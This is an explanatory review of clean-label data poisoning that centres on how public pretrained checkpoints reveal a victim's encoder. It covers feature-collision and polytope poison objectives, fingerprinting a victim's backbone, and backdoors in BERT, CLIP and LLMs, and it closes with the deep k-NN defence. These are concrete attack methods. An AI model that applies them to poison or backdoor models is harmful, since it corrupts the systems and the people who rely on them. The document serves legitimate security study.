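# Public pretrained checkpoints as a source of attacker knowledge for data poisoning

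## What does a poisoner need to know, and what does a public checkpoint reveal?

In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training examples so that the resulting machine-learning model makes mistakes that suit the attacker. Each added or altered example is called a poison. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse et al., 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, sorts the attacks by their aim. Indiscriminate poisoning lowers accuracy on all inputs. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answers only on inputs the attacker has picked. Backdoor poisoning trains the model to react to a trigger, such as a small patch in a picture, which the attacker later adds to any input they want the model to get wrong.

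Many people who train a model start from a public checkpoint, a file of trained weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that anyone can download. An attacker who wants to poison the training data can download the same file and prepare the poisons on the same network the victim will start from. How useful this is depends on what else the attacker needs to know.

Suppose a firm that runs an online marketplace wants software to sort sellers' photos into permitted and prohibited goods. It downloads CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, and keeps the part that processes images. It gathers a few thousand photos from the web, has its staff check the labels, and trains on the result. One seller has a photo of a banned knife and wants the classifier to label it as kitchenware. The seller cannot get into the firm's computers, but can put pictures on the web and wait for the firm's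 crawler to collect them. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang et al., 2018) pointed out this route. Because the staff check labels, a picture labelled "saucepan" must look like a saucepan, so the seller changes its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Such a picture is called a clean-label poison because its label looks correct to anyone who checks.

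### Encoder, head and the attacker's point of entry

The firm downloaded an encoder, a network that turns each picture into a list of numbers called the picture's features. The Inception network that Shafahi and colleagues attacked produces 2,048 features per picture. The firm adds a head on top of the encoder, a small layer that turns features into the firm's own labels. We write φ(x) for the features of picture x. A linear head has a list of weights w and a constant b for each class. It computes each class's score, w·φ(x) + b, and returns the class with the highest score.

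The firm can now train in two ways. Under frozen-encoder training, it fits only the head and leaves φ exactly as downloaded. Under full fine-tuning, it updates all the weights, so φ changes too. Papers use different terms for these methods. Cinà and colleagues use "fine-tuning" to mean the frozen case, while Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, call it "transfer learning" and contrast it with "end-to-end training". Methods in between update some of the weights, and Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *New Emerged Security and Privacy of Pre-trained Model*, observe that these become the practical choice as models grow.

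The seller only reads the CLIP file, but other attackers modify the checkpoint itself. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) altered the weights of the language model BERT before giving it to a simulated victim. After the victim fine-tuned every weight on clean film reviews, inserting rare letter strings such as "cf" flipped nearly all of the model's negative classifications to positive. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) mounted a similar attack on image encoders, including CLIP, with a backdoor that stays inactive until the victim fine-tunes the model. The backdoor worked on up to 97% of test images.

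An attacker can also act earlier, by poisoning the data that someone else will use to train the encoder. In *PoisonedEncoder*, Liu, Jia and Gong (2022) joined a target image to an image of the class they wanted it to be classified as, and added such composites to the unlabelled pretraining images. With 1% of the images poisoned, classifiers built on the resulting encoder misclassified the target in 40% to 100% of trials, depending on the datasets, even though the attacker knew neither the encoder's architecture nor its pretraining data.

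In both of those cases the victim downloads a bad file, so checking the file's source or scanning it might help. Neither would help against the seller, because the file is sound.

### What determines the trained model

Training is a procedure with several inputs. In symbols,

θ = Train(θ₀, D ∪ P, h, s),

where θ₀ stands for the starting weights, D for the victim's clean data, P for the poisons, h for the training settings, s for the random seed and θ for the final weights. The attacker chooses P. To choose it as well as possible, the attacker would have to solve one problem inside another: for every candidate set of poisons, work out which θ the training would produce, then measure how well that θ serves the attack. Cinà and colleagues use this two-level form, bilevel optimisation, as a common description of optimised poisoning attacks. Whatever input the attacker lacks, a guess or a surrogate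 must replace. A surrogate is a model that the attacker holds and uses in the victim's place.

Many poisoning attacks require no knowledge of the model. An attacker who controls the labels can mislabel some examples, and one who wants a backdoor can paste the same trigger into a number of examples. The attacker in *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for language models, inserts a small number of instruction-and-response pairs into the training set. Cinà and colleagues note that fixed triggers save computation but may work less well and may be easier for defenders to spot. Knowledge of the model is useful when the attacker computes the poison, especially for clean-label poisons, where the attacker can't change the label and can make only faint changes to the input.

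The table goes through the inputs for the marketplace firm.

| What shapes the trained model | In the example | Does the public checkpoint reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | CLIP's image encoder plus a head | Yes for the encoder. The head is the firm's choice, though a single linear layer is a fair guess |
| Starting weights | CLIP's weights; random numbers for the head | Yes for the encoder, no for the head |
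| Input processing | Image size, cropping, scaling of pixel values (for a language model, the tokenizer, which cuts text into units) | Usually, since publishers release it with the weights. The firm may change it |
| Training data | Several thousand labelled web photos | No. The attacker knows the poisons and can collect similar photos |
| Training settings | Which layers to update, learning rate, number of passes, random distortions of the images | No. Published recipes allow a guess |
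| Random seed | Initial head weights, order of the photos | No |
| Final weights | The classifier in use | Frozen encoder: yes, except for the head. Full fine-tuning: no |

The last row matters most. If the firm freezes the encoder, the seller can compute φ for the knife photo and every draft of a poison, and will get the same values as the firm if both process the photos the same way. The seller cannot see the head or where the firm's other photos lie in feature space. The seed hardly matters in this case because, as Zhu and colleagues note, the linear classifier that separates a given set of features has a unique solution. If the firm fine-tunes everything, the seller knows the encoder's starting weights but nothing certain about its final ones.

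The table omits knowledge of the test inputs because they play no part in training. Cinà and colleagues list this knowledge as a separate component and find it crucial for some attacks, since poisons made for one photo may not work on another photo of the same kind of object. The seller has this knowledge because he or she owns the knife photo. An attacker who wants a stranger's future photo to be misclassified lacks it, and the checkpoint does not provide it.

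### White-box, grey-box, black-box

Security researchers classify attackers by how much they know about the target system. A white-box attacker knows it fully, a black-box attacker knows almost nothing about it, and a grey-box attacker has partial knowledge. There is little agreement beyond these broad definitions. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, a white-box attacker knows the training data, the architecture and the training hyperparameters, among other things. Its grey-box class includes attackers who know the architecture but not the weights, as well as those who know the model and its weights but not the training data.

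Against the marketplace, a seller who knew the encoder's weights would be in a much stronger position than one who knew only its architecture. Two networks of the same design, trained separately, have different weights and so compute different features. Zhu and colleagues stress that a poison close to its target in one encoder's features may therefore not be close to it in another's. A seller who knew only the architecture would have to train a substitute encoder and hope that a poison made with it also worked on the firm's. With the weights, the seller could compute the firm's features directly.

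Papers on poisoning use "white-box", "grey-box" and "black-box" inconsistently. Shafahi and colleagues assume an attacker who knows "the model and its parameters" but has no knowledge of the training data. Zhu and colleagues call that white-box, while NIST's definition makes it grey-box. For Zhu and colleagues, a grey-box victim has the same architecture as one of the attacker's surrogates but different weights, because it was trained with a different seed. If the victim's architecture is not among the surrogates, they call the case black-box. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) defines a white-box attacker as one who knows the data, features, algorithm and parameters "at least partially". In *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* (2020), a study of regression models, the grey-box attacker lacks the training set but has another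 drawn from the same distribution. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that this meaning is its own. Success rates from two "grey-box" experiments may therefore not be comparable.

In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) found that the term "black-box" had been used both for an attacker who knew the full set of features and for one who had only the raw data. They proposed four separate scales instead of one: which features the attacker can read, what they know of the learning algorithm, which training examples they have, and which features they can modify. A public encoder supplies the features completely and the algorithm in part. It adds nothing on the other two scales, because it doesn't supply the training examples and the seller could already edit the pixels of the saucepan. Suciu and colleagues also report that security companies tend to protect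 their systems by keeping features secret rather than algorithms, a protection that a firm gives up when it builds on a public encoder.

The seller is a "near white-box" attacker, one who knows the victim's starting weights but not its data, training settings or final weights. Under NIST's definitions, this is a kind of grey-box attack. A separate name is useful because "grey-box" also covers an attacker who knows only the model's architecture. But "near" implies that the attacker loses little by not knowing the rest, and that claim needs an argument.

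### The argument in four premises

1. Victims start from public checkpoints.
2. The attacker can tell which checkpoint a given victim uses.
3. The victim's training leaves the features that matter to the attack nearly unchanged.
4. Those features are enough to design poisons that work, without the victim's data, settings or final weights.

If all four conditions hold, anyone who can download the checkpoint can poison data almost as well as an insider. The checkpoint may still help if one condition fails, but less.

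In an early statement of the idea, Shafahi and colleagues called their attacker's knowledge of the model "a reasonable assumption", arguing that practitioners frequently extract features with well-known networks such as ResNet and Inception, already trained on the photo collection ImageNet. This supports the claim that victims reuse checkpoints, but it does not show that an attacker can tell which well-known network a particular firm has picked. If the list of candidates is short, a guess may be enough.

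Not every paper assumes that the attacker can identify the base model. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), the attacker contributes examples to a language model's training set and knows what the model is for, but not which base model the provider uses, and so has to develop the attack on a surrogate. It is still reasonable to assume the attacker knows the base model when testing a defence. Kurita and colleagues, who give their attacker the victim's entire dataset in one setting, cite the old cryptographers' rule that a defence should not rely on secrecy. But that rule doesn't establish how often real attackers know the base model, which is an empirical question.

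The features stay fixed if the victim freezes the encoder, but they can change if the victim keeps training it. When Shafahi and colleagues started from pretrained weights and updated every layer, the network adjusted its early layers until the poison's features were again close to those of its own class. One poison had been enough against the frozen encoder. Against the fully updated network, they used about 50 poisons and an additional technique, and reached success rates of up to 60%.

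The fourth premise, that the features are sufficient, is the easiest to overrate. An experimenter plays both attacker and victim, so what they know as the victim can inform the attack. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) note in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* that many papers on data poisoning assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure. Zhu and colleagues give their attacker no access to the victim's weights, but still let it collect training data similar to the victim's. A high success rate supports the fourth premise only if the attacker in the experiment worked without the information that the checkpoint doesn't reveal.

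## How often do victims share a checkpoint, and can an attacker tell which one?

An attacker who prepares poisons on a public checkpoint has to use the same backbone as the victim, meaning the pretrained network from which the victim starts. If the attacker draws up a short list of candidates, the chance that it contains the victim's backbone is the sum of the candidates' shares among people who train models for that kind of task. No public count gives those shares. The nearest substitutes come from Hugging Face, the main website for publishing open models, which counts each model's downloads and lets uploaders name the model they started from.

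### How concentrated reuse is

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 prominent language models and the derivatives that other people made by fine-tuning or adapting them. In February 2026, 69% of new derivatives came from Alibaba's Qwen family and 11% from Meta's Llama.

Hugging Face's own totals are larger because it counts more kinds of model. Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives in March. Its summer report in August, quoted by Constellation Research, listed 151,448 Qwen derivatives and 82,506 derivatives of Google's models, with 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day. By the end of November, the Qwen total had passed 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news report. The three Qwen totals fit the daily rate fairly well.

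Companies with large budgets also build on models that others have trained. Most of the open models above 100 billion parameters that US organisations released in the first seven months of 2026 were modified versions of Chinese models, according to the Chinese news article *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* from 华尔街见闻. Some were fine-tuned, while others were only compressed or adapted to particular chips.

Among encoders such as the marketplace firm's CLIP, by contrast, no single family dominates and many old models remain popular. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. Counting only downloads in the first year after each model's creation, the standard English version of BERT accounted for 2.9% and a large version of CLIP for 2.1%. Old encoders also circulate in new files. A copy of a smaller CLIP,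 converted to another file format, accounted for 0.8% of downloads of models created in the last year of the study.

Encoders also lead in more recent figures. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* covers the 3,000 most downloaded models over the 30 days up to July 9, 2026. The most downloaded was all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small encoder that turns sentences into features, with 255.4 million downloads, or 9.1% of the sample's total. The top ten accounted for 24.8%, and only one of them was a text generator. Models that fill in missing words, the task on which Google trained BERT, accounted for 7.1%. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the summer report, adds that thirteen of the 25 most downloaded models date from 2022 and none from 2026.

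Some of the most quoted figures make an attacker's list of candidate models look shorter than it would be. 华尔街见闻 reports that 1.5% of the models on Hugging Face account for 99.2% of all downloads, but 1.5% of nearly three million is about 44,000 models. Hugging Face stated in March that the top 200 models account for 49.6% of downloads. In Longpre and colleagues' paper, that percentage is the share for 2,875 models, which they got by pooling the 200 most downloaded models from each of 265 weeks. An attacker with enough computing power might work through 200 candidates, but working through 2,875 would be much less practical.

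### Downloads, derivatives and actual victims

Download counts don't measure how many people train a model from a checkpoint. Hugging Face counts requests for certain files, such as a model's configuration file, and Friedman notes that the count includes HEAD requests, which ask for information about a file without fetching it. Automated tests that load the same model every night add to the total each time. Lambert and Brand point out that a company that downloads a model once and copies it to a thousand of its own machines may add only one. Many people who download a sentence encoder use it unchanged, for instance to search documents, so they have no training run for an attacker to poison.

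This problem is worst for the old encoders. Longpre and colleagues attribute the disproportionate downloads of pre-2023 models to outdated software that keeps loading them without meaningfully using them. For example, vLLM, a program for running language models, automatically downloads a small 2022 Meta model during its own testing. They therefore count only downloads from each model's first year. The 2022 models in the summer report's top 25 may owe part of their rank to such software. But the first-year rule also excludes anyone who deliberately chose an older version of CLIP in 2025, so the 2.1% isn't CLIP's share of current users either. Both figures support the view that old encoders remain in wide use, but neither is precise enough for the seller to calculate odds.

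Derivatives are better evidence of training because somebody has changed the model, though often only its format. The AI Wire reports 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a format for running models on ordinary computers. Qwen's own developers published 54 of them. If Hugging Face's 151,448 derivatives include all of these, nearly a fifth of the total is conversions. Lambert and Brand exclude conversions and any derivative with five downloads or fewer. The count depends heavily on which models are included. Hugging Face's March figure rises from 113,000 to over 200,000 if it includes every model tagged "Qwen", and Alibaba claims more than 300,000, according to *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026).

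Conversions inflate the number of victims but make the attacker's guess only slightly less accurate. A converted copy contains the original weights, sometimes rounded to save space. The third-largest source of derivatives in the summer report is Unsloth, a community account that publishes compressed and ready-to-fine-tune builds of other developers' models. A victim who starts from Unsloth's build of a Qwen model starts from nearly the same network that the attacker can download from Alibaba.

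These counts leave out models that people fine-tune and keep private. The marketplace firm would have no reason to upload its classifier, and neither would most companies that train on their own customers' data. Such companies are the victims an attacker would most want to reach. If they choose backbones differently from the hobbyists and researchers who upload their work, the public shares are wrong for them, and outsiders can't tell in which direction.

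Guessing the checkpoint is also much harder than guessing the family. Lambert and Brand count 66 models in the Qwen3 series alone, and Rai gives more than 460 for Qwen as a whole. These models differ in size and training, and therefore in weights. Uneven usage within the family helps the attacker somewhat. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models (0.6 to 8 billion parameters), including their compressed versions, accounted for 32.9 million of Qwen's 153.6 million downloads, or 21%. If people choose models to fine-tune in the same proportions as they download them, a rough estimate is that those six would cover 15% of new language-model derivatives (0.69 × 0.21), compared with 69% for the whole Qwen family.

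An attacker could do better than this by looking up exact parents, because uploaders can record the specific model they started from, not just its family. The seller's job is easier still, at least if the firm uses CLIP, because OpenAI released only nine versions of it. However, other groups have since trained many networks of the same kind on other data.

### How a backbone becomes known

An attacker may be able to identify the victim's checkpoint from public information. On Hugging Face, a model's page (its model card) can carry a "base_model" tag that names the model's exact parent. Lambert and Brand built their derivative counts from these tags. Researchers normally name their backbone in their papers. Companies that offer fine-tuning as a service list the models they support, so an attacker who learns which service the victim uses can take the candidates from that list. Hugging Face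 notes that one such service, Thinking Machines' Tinker, offers only open-weight models. A job advertisement that asks for experience with Qwen narrows the candidates to a model family at most.

Licences sometimes require disclosure. Meta's licence for recent Llama models requires anyone who offers a product containing them to display the words "Built with Llama", and anyone who distributes a model made from them to start that model's name with "Llama". Many Qwen models carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which requires notices only from people who distribute the files. A company that runs one of these Qwen models on its own servers and sells only the outputs doesn't have to disclose which model it uses.

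These records have gaps and errors. Longpre and colleagues hired annotators to work out, among other things, which models derived from which, because Hugging Face's metadata often lacks such details. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg studied 1.86 million models on the site and traced the family trees of fine-tuned models in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). Over successive generations, licences tended to become more permissive, often in breach of the parent's terms, and model cards became shorter and relied more on templates. A model that has been adapted several times is therefore less likely to retain the original licence notice or a detailed card.

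If the victim has disclosed nothing but lets people use the finished model, the attacker can test it. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2022) developed a way to do this for image classifiers in *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning*. ("Teacher" is their word for the backbone.) The attacker needs the weights of each candidate encoder and permission to submit pictures. For a candidate encoder φ and an ordinary picture x, the attacker searches for a synthetic picture x′ that makes

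‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖²

as small as possible. The two pictures may look nothing alike, but the candidate encoder gives them nearly the same features. The attacker then submits both to the victim's classifier. A head sees only features, so if the victim froze that encoder, the two pictures should get the same label, whatever the head has learned. A different encoder would usually give them different features, and often different labels. The attacker repeats this with more pairs and more candidates and picks the encoder whose pairs agree most often.

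The method requires only the classifier's predicted labels, not its confidence scores, architecture or training data. Chen and colleagues identified the backbone accurately with few queries.

The number of queries the seller would need depends on how common each label is. Suppose the firm's classifier marks 95% of pictures "permitted" and the rest "prohibited". Two unrelated pictures would get the same label about 90% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²), so a wrong candidate would agree on 20 out of 20 pairs about one time in seven. The seller can avoid this by starting from pictures that the classifier marks "prohibited", because an unrelated synthetic picture would rarely get that label by chance.

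Other difficulties are harder to avoid. If the victim's encoder isn't on the attacker's list, the best match is either wrong or too weak to act on. Full fine-tuning changes φ, so pairs that matched under the downloaded weights may no longer match in the finished model. Unusual cropping or scaling can also break a match by changing the pictures before they reach the encoder.

For language models, the test in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) sends the same prompts to the model under investigation and to a candidate parent, and measures how often their outputs agree. Any two competent language models will agree on some prompts, so the test also measures how often the model under investigation agrees with a set of unrelated models. If it agrees with the candidate significantly more often, the test reports a family relationship. It requires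 only the ability to send prompts and read the replies. The test also corrects for checking many candidates at once, since with enough candidates, one will look related by chance.

Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on more than 600 models with 30 million to 4 billion parameters. Between 90% and 95% of the relationships it reported were real, and it found 80% to 90% of those that existed. These are good results for a test with so little access, but many companies now fine-tune much larger models, and heavy further training would make a model's parent harder to recognise. Two models fine-tuned from the same base will also resemble each other although neither comes from the other, so an attacker might correctly identify the family and still prepare poisons on a sibling of the victim's backbone.

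### The poisoner usually has to predict

Both tests require querying a trained model, and a poisoner often acts before one exists. The seller has to put the altered saucepan pictures on the web before the firm's crawler visits, when the firm may not have trained a classifier or even chosen an encoder. Chen and colleagues' method can't help the seller at that point, and a model card that the firm publishes after training also comes too late.

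The seller can get around this if the firm already runs a classifier and retrains it every few months on new photos. The seller can then fingerprint the current version and bet that the next one will use the same encoder. A company that has built other software around one encoder's features has good reason to keep it. Past papers, old model cards and the list of models a fine-tuning service offers also give evidence of earlier choices. The value of all this evidence depends on how often victims switch encoders.

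Preferences among language models change quickly. In Lambert and Brand's figures, Meta's share of new derivatives peaked at 44% in August 2024 and had fallen to 11% by February 2026. Qwen's share was 1% in January 2024. An attacker who picked the most popular family in the summer of 2024 would have been wrong about most new derivatives eighteen months later. Checkpoints within a family change even faster. Alibaba released Qwen 2.5 in September 2024, Qwen3 in April 2025, Qwen3.5 in February 2026 and, according to 凤凰网, Qwen3.8-27B in August 2026. Hugging Face cites research finding that engagement with a new open model lasts about six weeks on average.

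Encoders seem to stay in use much longer. Over half of the top 25 models are four years old, and automatic downloads are unlikely to account for that, even if they inflate the counts substantially. The seller who picks a well-known version of CLIP this year can reasonably expect it to be a plausible choice next year too. An attacker can also prepare poisons on several candidates at once, but how much this helps depends on how well a poison made for one backbone works on another.

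Researching the victim doesn't help an attacker if the victim's backbone doesn't exist yet. Data can sit on the web or in a company's archive for years before someone trains on it. A poison that an attacker prepared on a Qwen3 model and posted in January 2026 could end up in the training data of a victim who starts from Qwen3.8-27B, which Alibaba released seven months later.

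## Why is a frozen public encoder close to full knowledge of the victim?

An attacker gains most from the right checkpoint when the victim freezes it. The seller can then compute the features φ(x) of any picture x just as the marketplace firm does, and only the firm's head remains unknown.

Suppose the firm uses two labels, "permitted" and "prohibited". Its linear head then needs only one score, w·φ(x) + b, rather than one for each class. A positive score means "permitted" and a negative score means "prohibited". The points that score zero form a flat boundary through feature space. The seller knows that this boundary is flat but not where it runs, because that depends on several thousand photos the seller has never seen. Some facts, however, hold for every flat boundary. For example, two pictures with identical features always get the same label.

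### Feature collision

Shafahi and colleagues built their attack on that fact. The attacker has a target picture t, here the photo of the banned knife, and an ordinary picture u from the class that the target should end up in, here a saucepan. The poison p is the picture x that makes the following sum as small as possible:

‖φ(x) − φ(t)‖² + β‖x − u‖²

The term ‖φ(x) − φ(t)‖² is the squared distance between the features of x and those of the knife. Shrinking it moves the poison onto the knife in feature space, which Shafahi and colleagues call a feature collision. The term ‖x − u‖² is the squared distance in pixels from the original saucepan. Keeping it small makes the poison look like a saucepan, so the firm's staff label it "permitted". β sets the balance between the two terms. Both can be small at once because the encoder is complex and nonlinear enough that slight changes to many pixels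 can move the features a long way.

The sum requires only φ, t and u, all of which the seller has. It doesn't involve the firm's photos, training settings or head.

A head trained on clean photos would classify the poison as prohibited, because its features lie among those of prohibited goods. But the poison is labeled "permitted", so training turns the boundary until the poison is on the permitted side. The knife photo isn't in the training set, so it has no label to keep it on the prohibited side. Its features are very close to the poison's, so it usually ends up on the permitted side too.

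The collision doesn't have to be exact. The target's score equals the poison's score plus w·(φ(t) − φ(p)), a term whose size is at most ‖w‖ times the distance between the two pictures' features. The target therefore gets the poison's label whenever it is closer to the poison in feature space than the poison is to the boundary. Zhu and colleagues state the same condition in terms of the poison's margin, its distance from the boundary.

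### The dog-and-fish experiment

Shafahi and colleagues tested the attack on InceptionV3, pretrained on ImageNet. They froze everything except the final layer and trained that layer to tell dogs from fish, using 900 pictures of each plus one poison. The attack succeeded in all 1,099 trials, each with a different test picture as the target. The poisoned classifiers gave the target the wrong label with a median confidence of 99.6%. Their overall test accuracy fell from 99.5% by an average of 0.2 percentage points, and by at most 0.4 points.

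The poison turned the boundary by 23 degrees on average, mostly during the first pass through the training data. Shafahi and colleagues infer that the attack might succeed even if the victim chose poor training settings, which would help an attacker who can only guess them. The attack also succeeded every time when they limited the change in each pixel to 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. Adding cats as a third class made no difference in a further 100 trials.

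A year earlier, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, had attacked the same kind of classifier using influence functions, which estimate how a trained model's error on one picture would change if someone slightly altered a training example. To compute this estimate, the attacker needs the trained head and the victim's training data. Koh and Liang also retrained the head after every adjustment. Of the 591 test pictures that the model had classified correctly, they flipped the label of 335 (57%) by altering one of the 1,800 training pictures, 77% by altering two, and all but one by altering ten.

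Shafahi and colleagues' attacker succeeded more often than Koh and Liang's while knowing much less. However, Koh and Liang limited pixel changes more strictly, allowing only changes so small that they vanish when each pixel is rounded to one of the usual 256 levels. Ordinary image files store only the rounded values, so the seller couldn't put such a poison on the web. With a looser limit, Koh and Liang's attack would probably have succeeded more often.

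Shafahi and colleagues warn that a 100% success rate isn't generally possible. Their head had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training examples. With more weights than examples, and no duplicate examples, some head will fit every training label, including the poison's. The marketplace firm has several thousand photos. If its encoder produces fewer features than that, the other photos may outweigh the poison, and the trained head may misclassify it.

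### Surrounding the target

A collision demands a lot of a single picture, because hundreds or thousands of features have to match at once. Zhu and colleagues found a looser condition that several poisons can meet together. Suppose the target's features are a weighted average of the features of n poisons,

φ(t) = c₁φ(p₁) + … + cₙφ(pₙ),

where none of the weights c₁, …, cₙ is negative and they add up to 1. Then every linear head that gives all the poisons a certain label also gives the target that label. All the possible weighted averages together make up a shape called a convex polytope. For two poisons it is the line segment between them, and for three it is a triangle. The target has to lie somewhere in it.

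The proof takes four steps.

1. Take any linear head. For a point z in feature space, let m(z) be the score of the poisons' label minus the score of some other label. Both scores are linear, so m(z) has the form w·z + b.
2. The head gives every poison the intended label, so m is positive at every poison.
3. Because the weights add up to 1, the constant b comes through the averaging unchanged, and m(φ(t)) = c₁m(φ(p₁)) + … + cₙm(φ(pₙ)).
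4. A weighted average of positive numbers is positive, so the poisons' label beats the other label at the target too. The same argument works against every other label.

The attacker therefore doesn't need to know the head, as long as it gives the poisons their own label.

In an example with only two features, x and y, the poisons are at (1,3) and (3,1), and the target is halfway between them at (2,2). Any linear head Ax + By + C gives the poisons scores of A + 3B + C and 3A + B + C. The target's score, 2A + 2B + C, is the average of these, so if both poisons score above zero, the target does too. For instance, the head 5 − x − y gives all three a score of +1.

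Suppose the victim uses a different encoder, which leaves the poisons where they were but puts the target at (3,3). The head 5 − x − y still gives each poison +1, but it gives the target −1, so the attack fails. Another head, x + y − 3, also gives each poison +1 but gives the target +3, so the attack succeeds. The victim's other training data determines which head it learns. For example, if the data includes clean photos of knives at (4,4), only 5 − x − y classifies them correctly. An attacker with the wrong encoder therefore again needs to know about the victim's data.

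Zhu and colleagues also proved the converse, that if the target is outside the polytope, at least one linear head labels all the poisons as the attacker intends and still gets the target right. The boundary of one such head crosses the line from the target to the nearest point of the polytope at its midpoint and at right angles, so the target is on one side and all the poisons are on the other. The attack is then not guaranteed to work, but it can still work because the victim may end up with a different head. It also works if the target is closer to the polytope than any of the poisons is to the victim's boundary. The target can be close to any point of the polytope, so the poisons don't have to be close to it individually, as collision poisons do.

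### When the head gets the poisons wrong

The attacker can't guarantee that the trained head will assign the poisons the label they carry. Suppose that in the two-feature example the firm has a training photo of another knife at (2,2), correctly labelled "prohibited". By the proof above, no linear head can fit both the poisons and this photo. If the trained head assigns one of the poisons a different label, the guarantee no longer applies. In the dog-and-fish experiment, the surplus of weights ruled out such conflicts.

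*Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) made the attack more robust by aiming to put the target at the centre of the polytope. Zhu and colleagues' method searches for the weights as well as the poisons, and its objective is met once the target is anywhere in the polytope, even on its edge. Aghakhani and colleagues found that the resulting weights are uneven, so that some poisons contribute little, and they fixed every weight at 1/n instead. Their main aim was to make poisons that work on unfamiliar networks, but equal weights also help when the head misclassifies a poison. Suppose a head scores four poisons at +1 and the fifth at −2. With equal weights, the target scores +0.4 and the attack still succeeds. With a weight of 0.6 on the fifth poison and 0.1 on each of the others, the target scores −0.8 and the attack fails.

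Knowing only that the victim's classifier is linear may also help attackers who can change labels. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) gives the example of a loan applicant who corrupts a lender's data to get a loan approved, without knowing the training procedure or the resulting classifier. The paper studies the smallest number of label changes after which some linear classifier would approve the loan. The seller can't change labels, but the polytope condition offers a stronger assurance because it covers every linear head that labels the poisons correctly.

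### Success rates with a known encoder

Feature collision has done much worse in later tests than in the dog-and-fish experiment, even when the attacker had the victim's exact encoder. Aghakhani and colleagues summarise a benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues that compared the attacks under the same rules. The benchmark used CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photos in ten classes, and TinyImageNet, which has somewhat larger photos and more classes. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the benchmark's CIFAR-10 setting to compare easy and difficult targets. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) reran the attacks to test defences. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against undefended victims.

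| Test | Poisons | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Bullseye polytope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues, dogs and fish | 1 | 100% | – | – |
| Benchmark, CIFAR-10 | 25 | 22% | 33% | 85% |
| Benchmark, TinyImageNet | 250 | 49% | 14% | 100% |
| Xu and colleagues, targets that clean models classify most reliably | 25 | 1.2% | – | 49.8% |
| Xu and colleagues, targets that clean models classify least reliably | 25 | 28.4% | – | 94.7% |
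| Han and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 500 | 15–35% | – | 95–100% |

Image size may explain part of the drop for feature collision. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 by 32 pixels, which leaves the attacker little to adjust. In the dog-and-fish experiment, Shafahi and colleagues needed fewer steps to make a poison when the original image had higher resolution. The marketplace firm's photos would be larger than CIFAR-10's, which should help the seller.

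The convex-polytope attack also did poorly in the benchmark, despite its guarantee. The proof assumes that the target lies in the polytope and that the head labels the poisons correctly, but it doesn't show that an attacker can meet these conditions with faint changes to a few pictures. The bullseye version did much better under the same pixel limit. Xu and colleagues needed about 100 seconds per bullseye attack on a single graphics card, compared with 40 seconds for feature collision and over an hour for the original polytope method.

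Success also depends heavily on the target. Xu and colleagues trained many clean models and measured how confidently they recognised each test picture. In their frozen-encoder test, the finished clean models classified every target correctly, yet the bullseye attack succeeded almost twice as often on the least reliably classified ones. An average over random targets hides this difference. Shafahi and colleagues likewise advise an attacker who has a choice to pick an outlier, a picture unlike most others of its class. The seller could photograph the knife in several ways, compute the features of each photo, and keep the one whose features lie furthest from those of other knives.

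These figures support the claim that an attacker with the exact encoder can often succeed without knowing the victim's other details, at least with the bullseye attack. Most of that success depends on having the encoder's weights. In the CIFAR-10 benchmark, the bullseye attack's success rate fell from 85% to 10% when the victim's encoder had the same architecture but different weights. The figures don't show that an attacker can succeed without any knowledge of the victim's data. Xu and colleagues assume the attacker knows the clean training set, and the poisons in their experiments are altered pictures from it. The seller would have to use similar photos from the web instead.

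### The defender has the same encoder

The firm can also compute φ, and poisons that look normal to a person can look very odd in feature space. Koh and Liang noticed this in their own attack when they compared each alteration with the average distance between a training picture and the centre of its class. The alteration was less than 1% of that distance in pixels but about as large as that distance in features. If a saucepan picture has nearly the same features as a knife picture, it is labelled "permitted" but sits in the middle of a group labelled "prohibited", and the firm can search for such cases.

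*Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) turns this idea into a filter. For each training example, the defender finds the k other examples with the nearest features. If the example's label isn't the most common among these neighbours, the defender removes the example before training.

Suppose there are n poisons among the knives. Each poison has at most n − 1 other poisons among its k nearest neighbours, so if k is more than twice n, most of the neighbours are clean. Most should also be knives, since the poison lies among knives. The majority label is then "prohibited", and the filter removes the poison. The defender doesn't know n but can choose a large k. Peri and colleagues recommend setting k to one to two times the number of examples in the largest class. With a larger k, the filter starts to remove too many clean examples.

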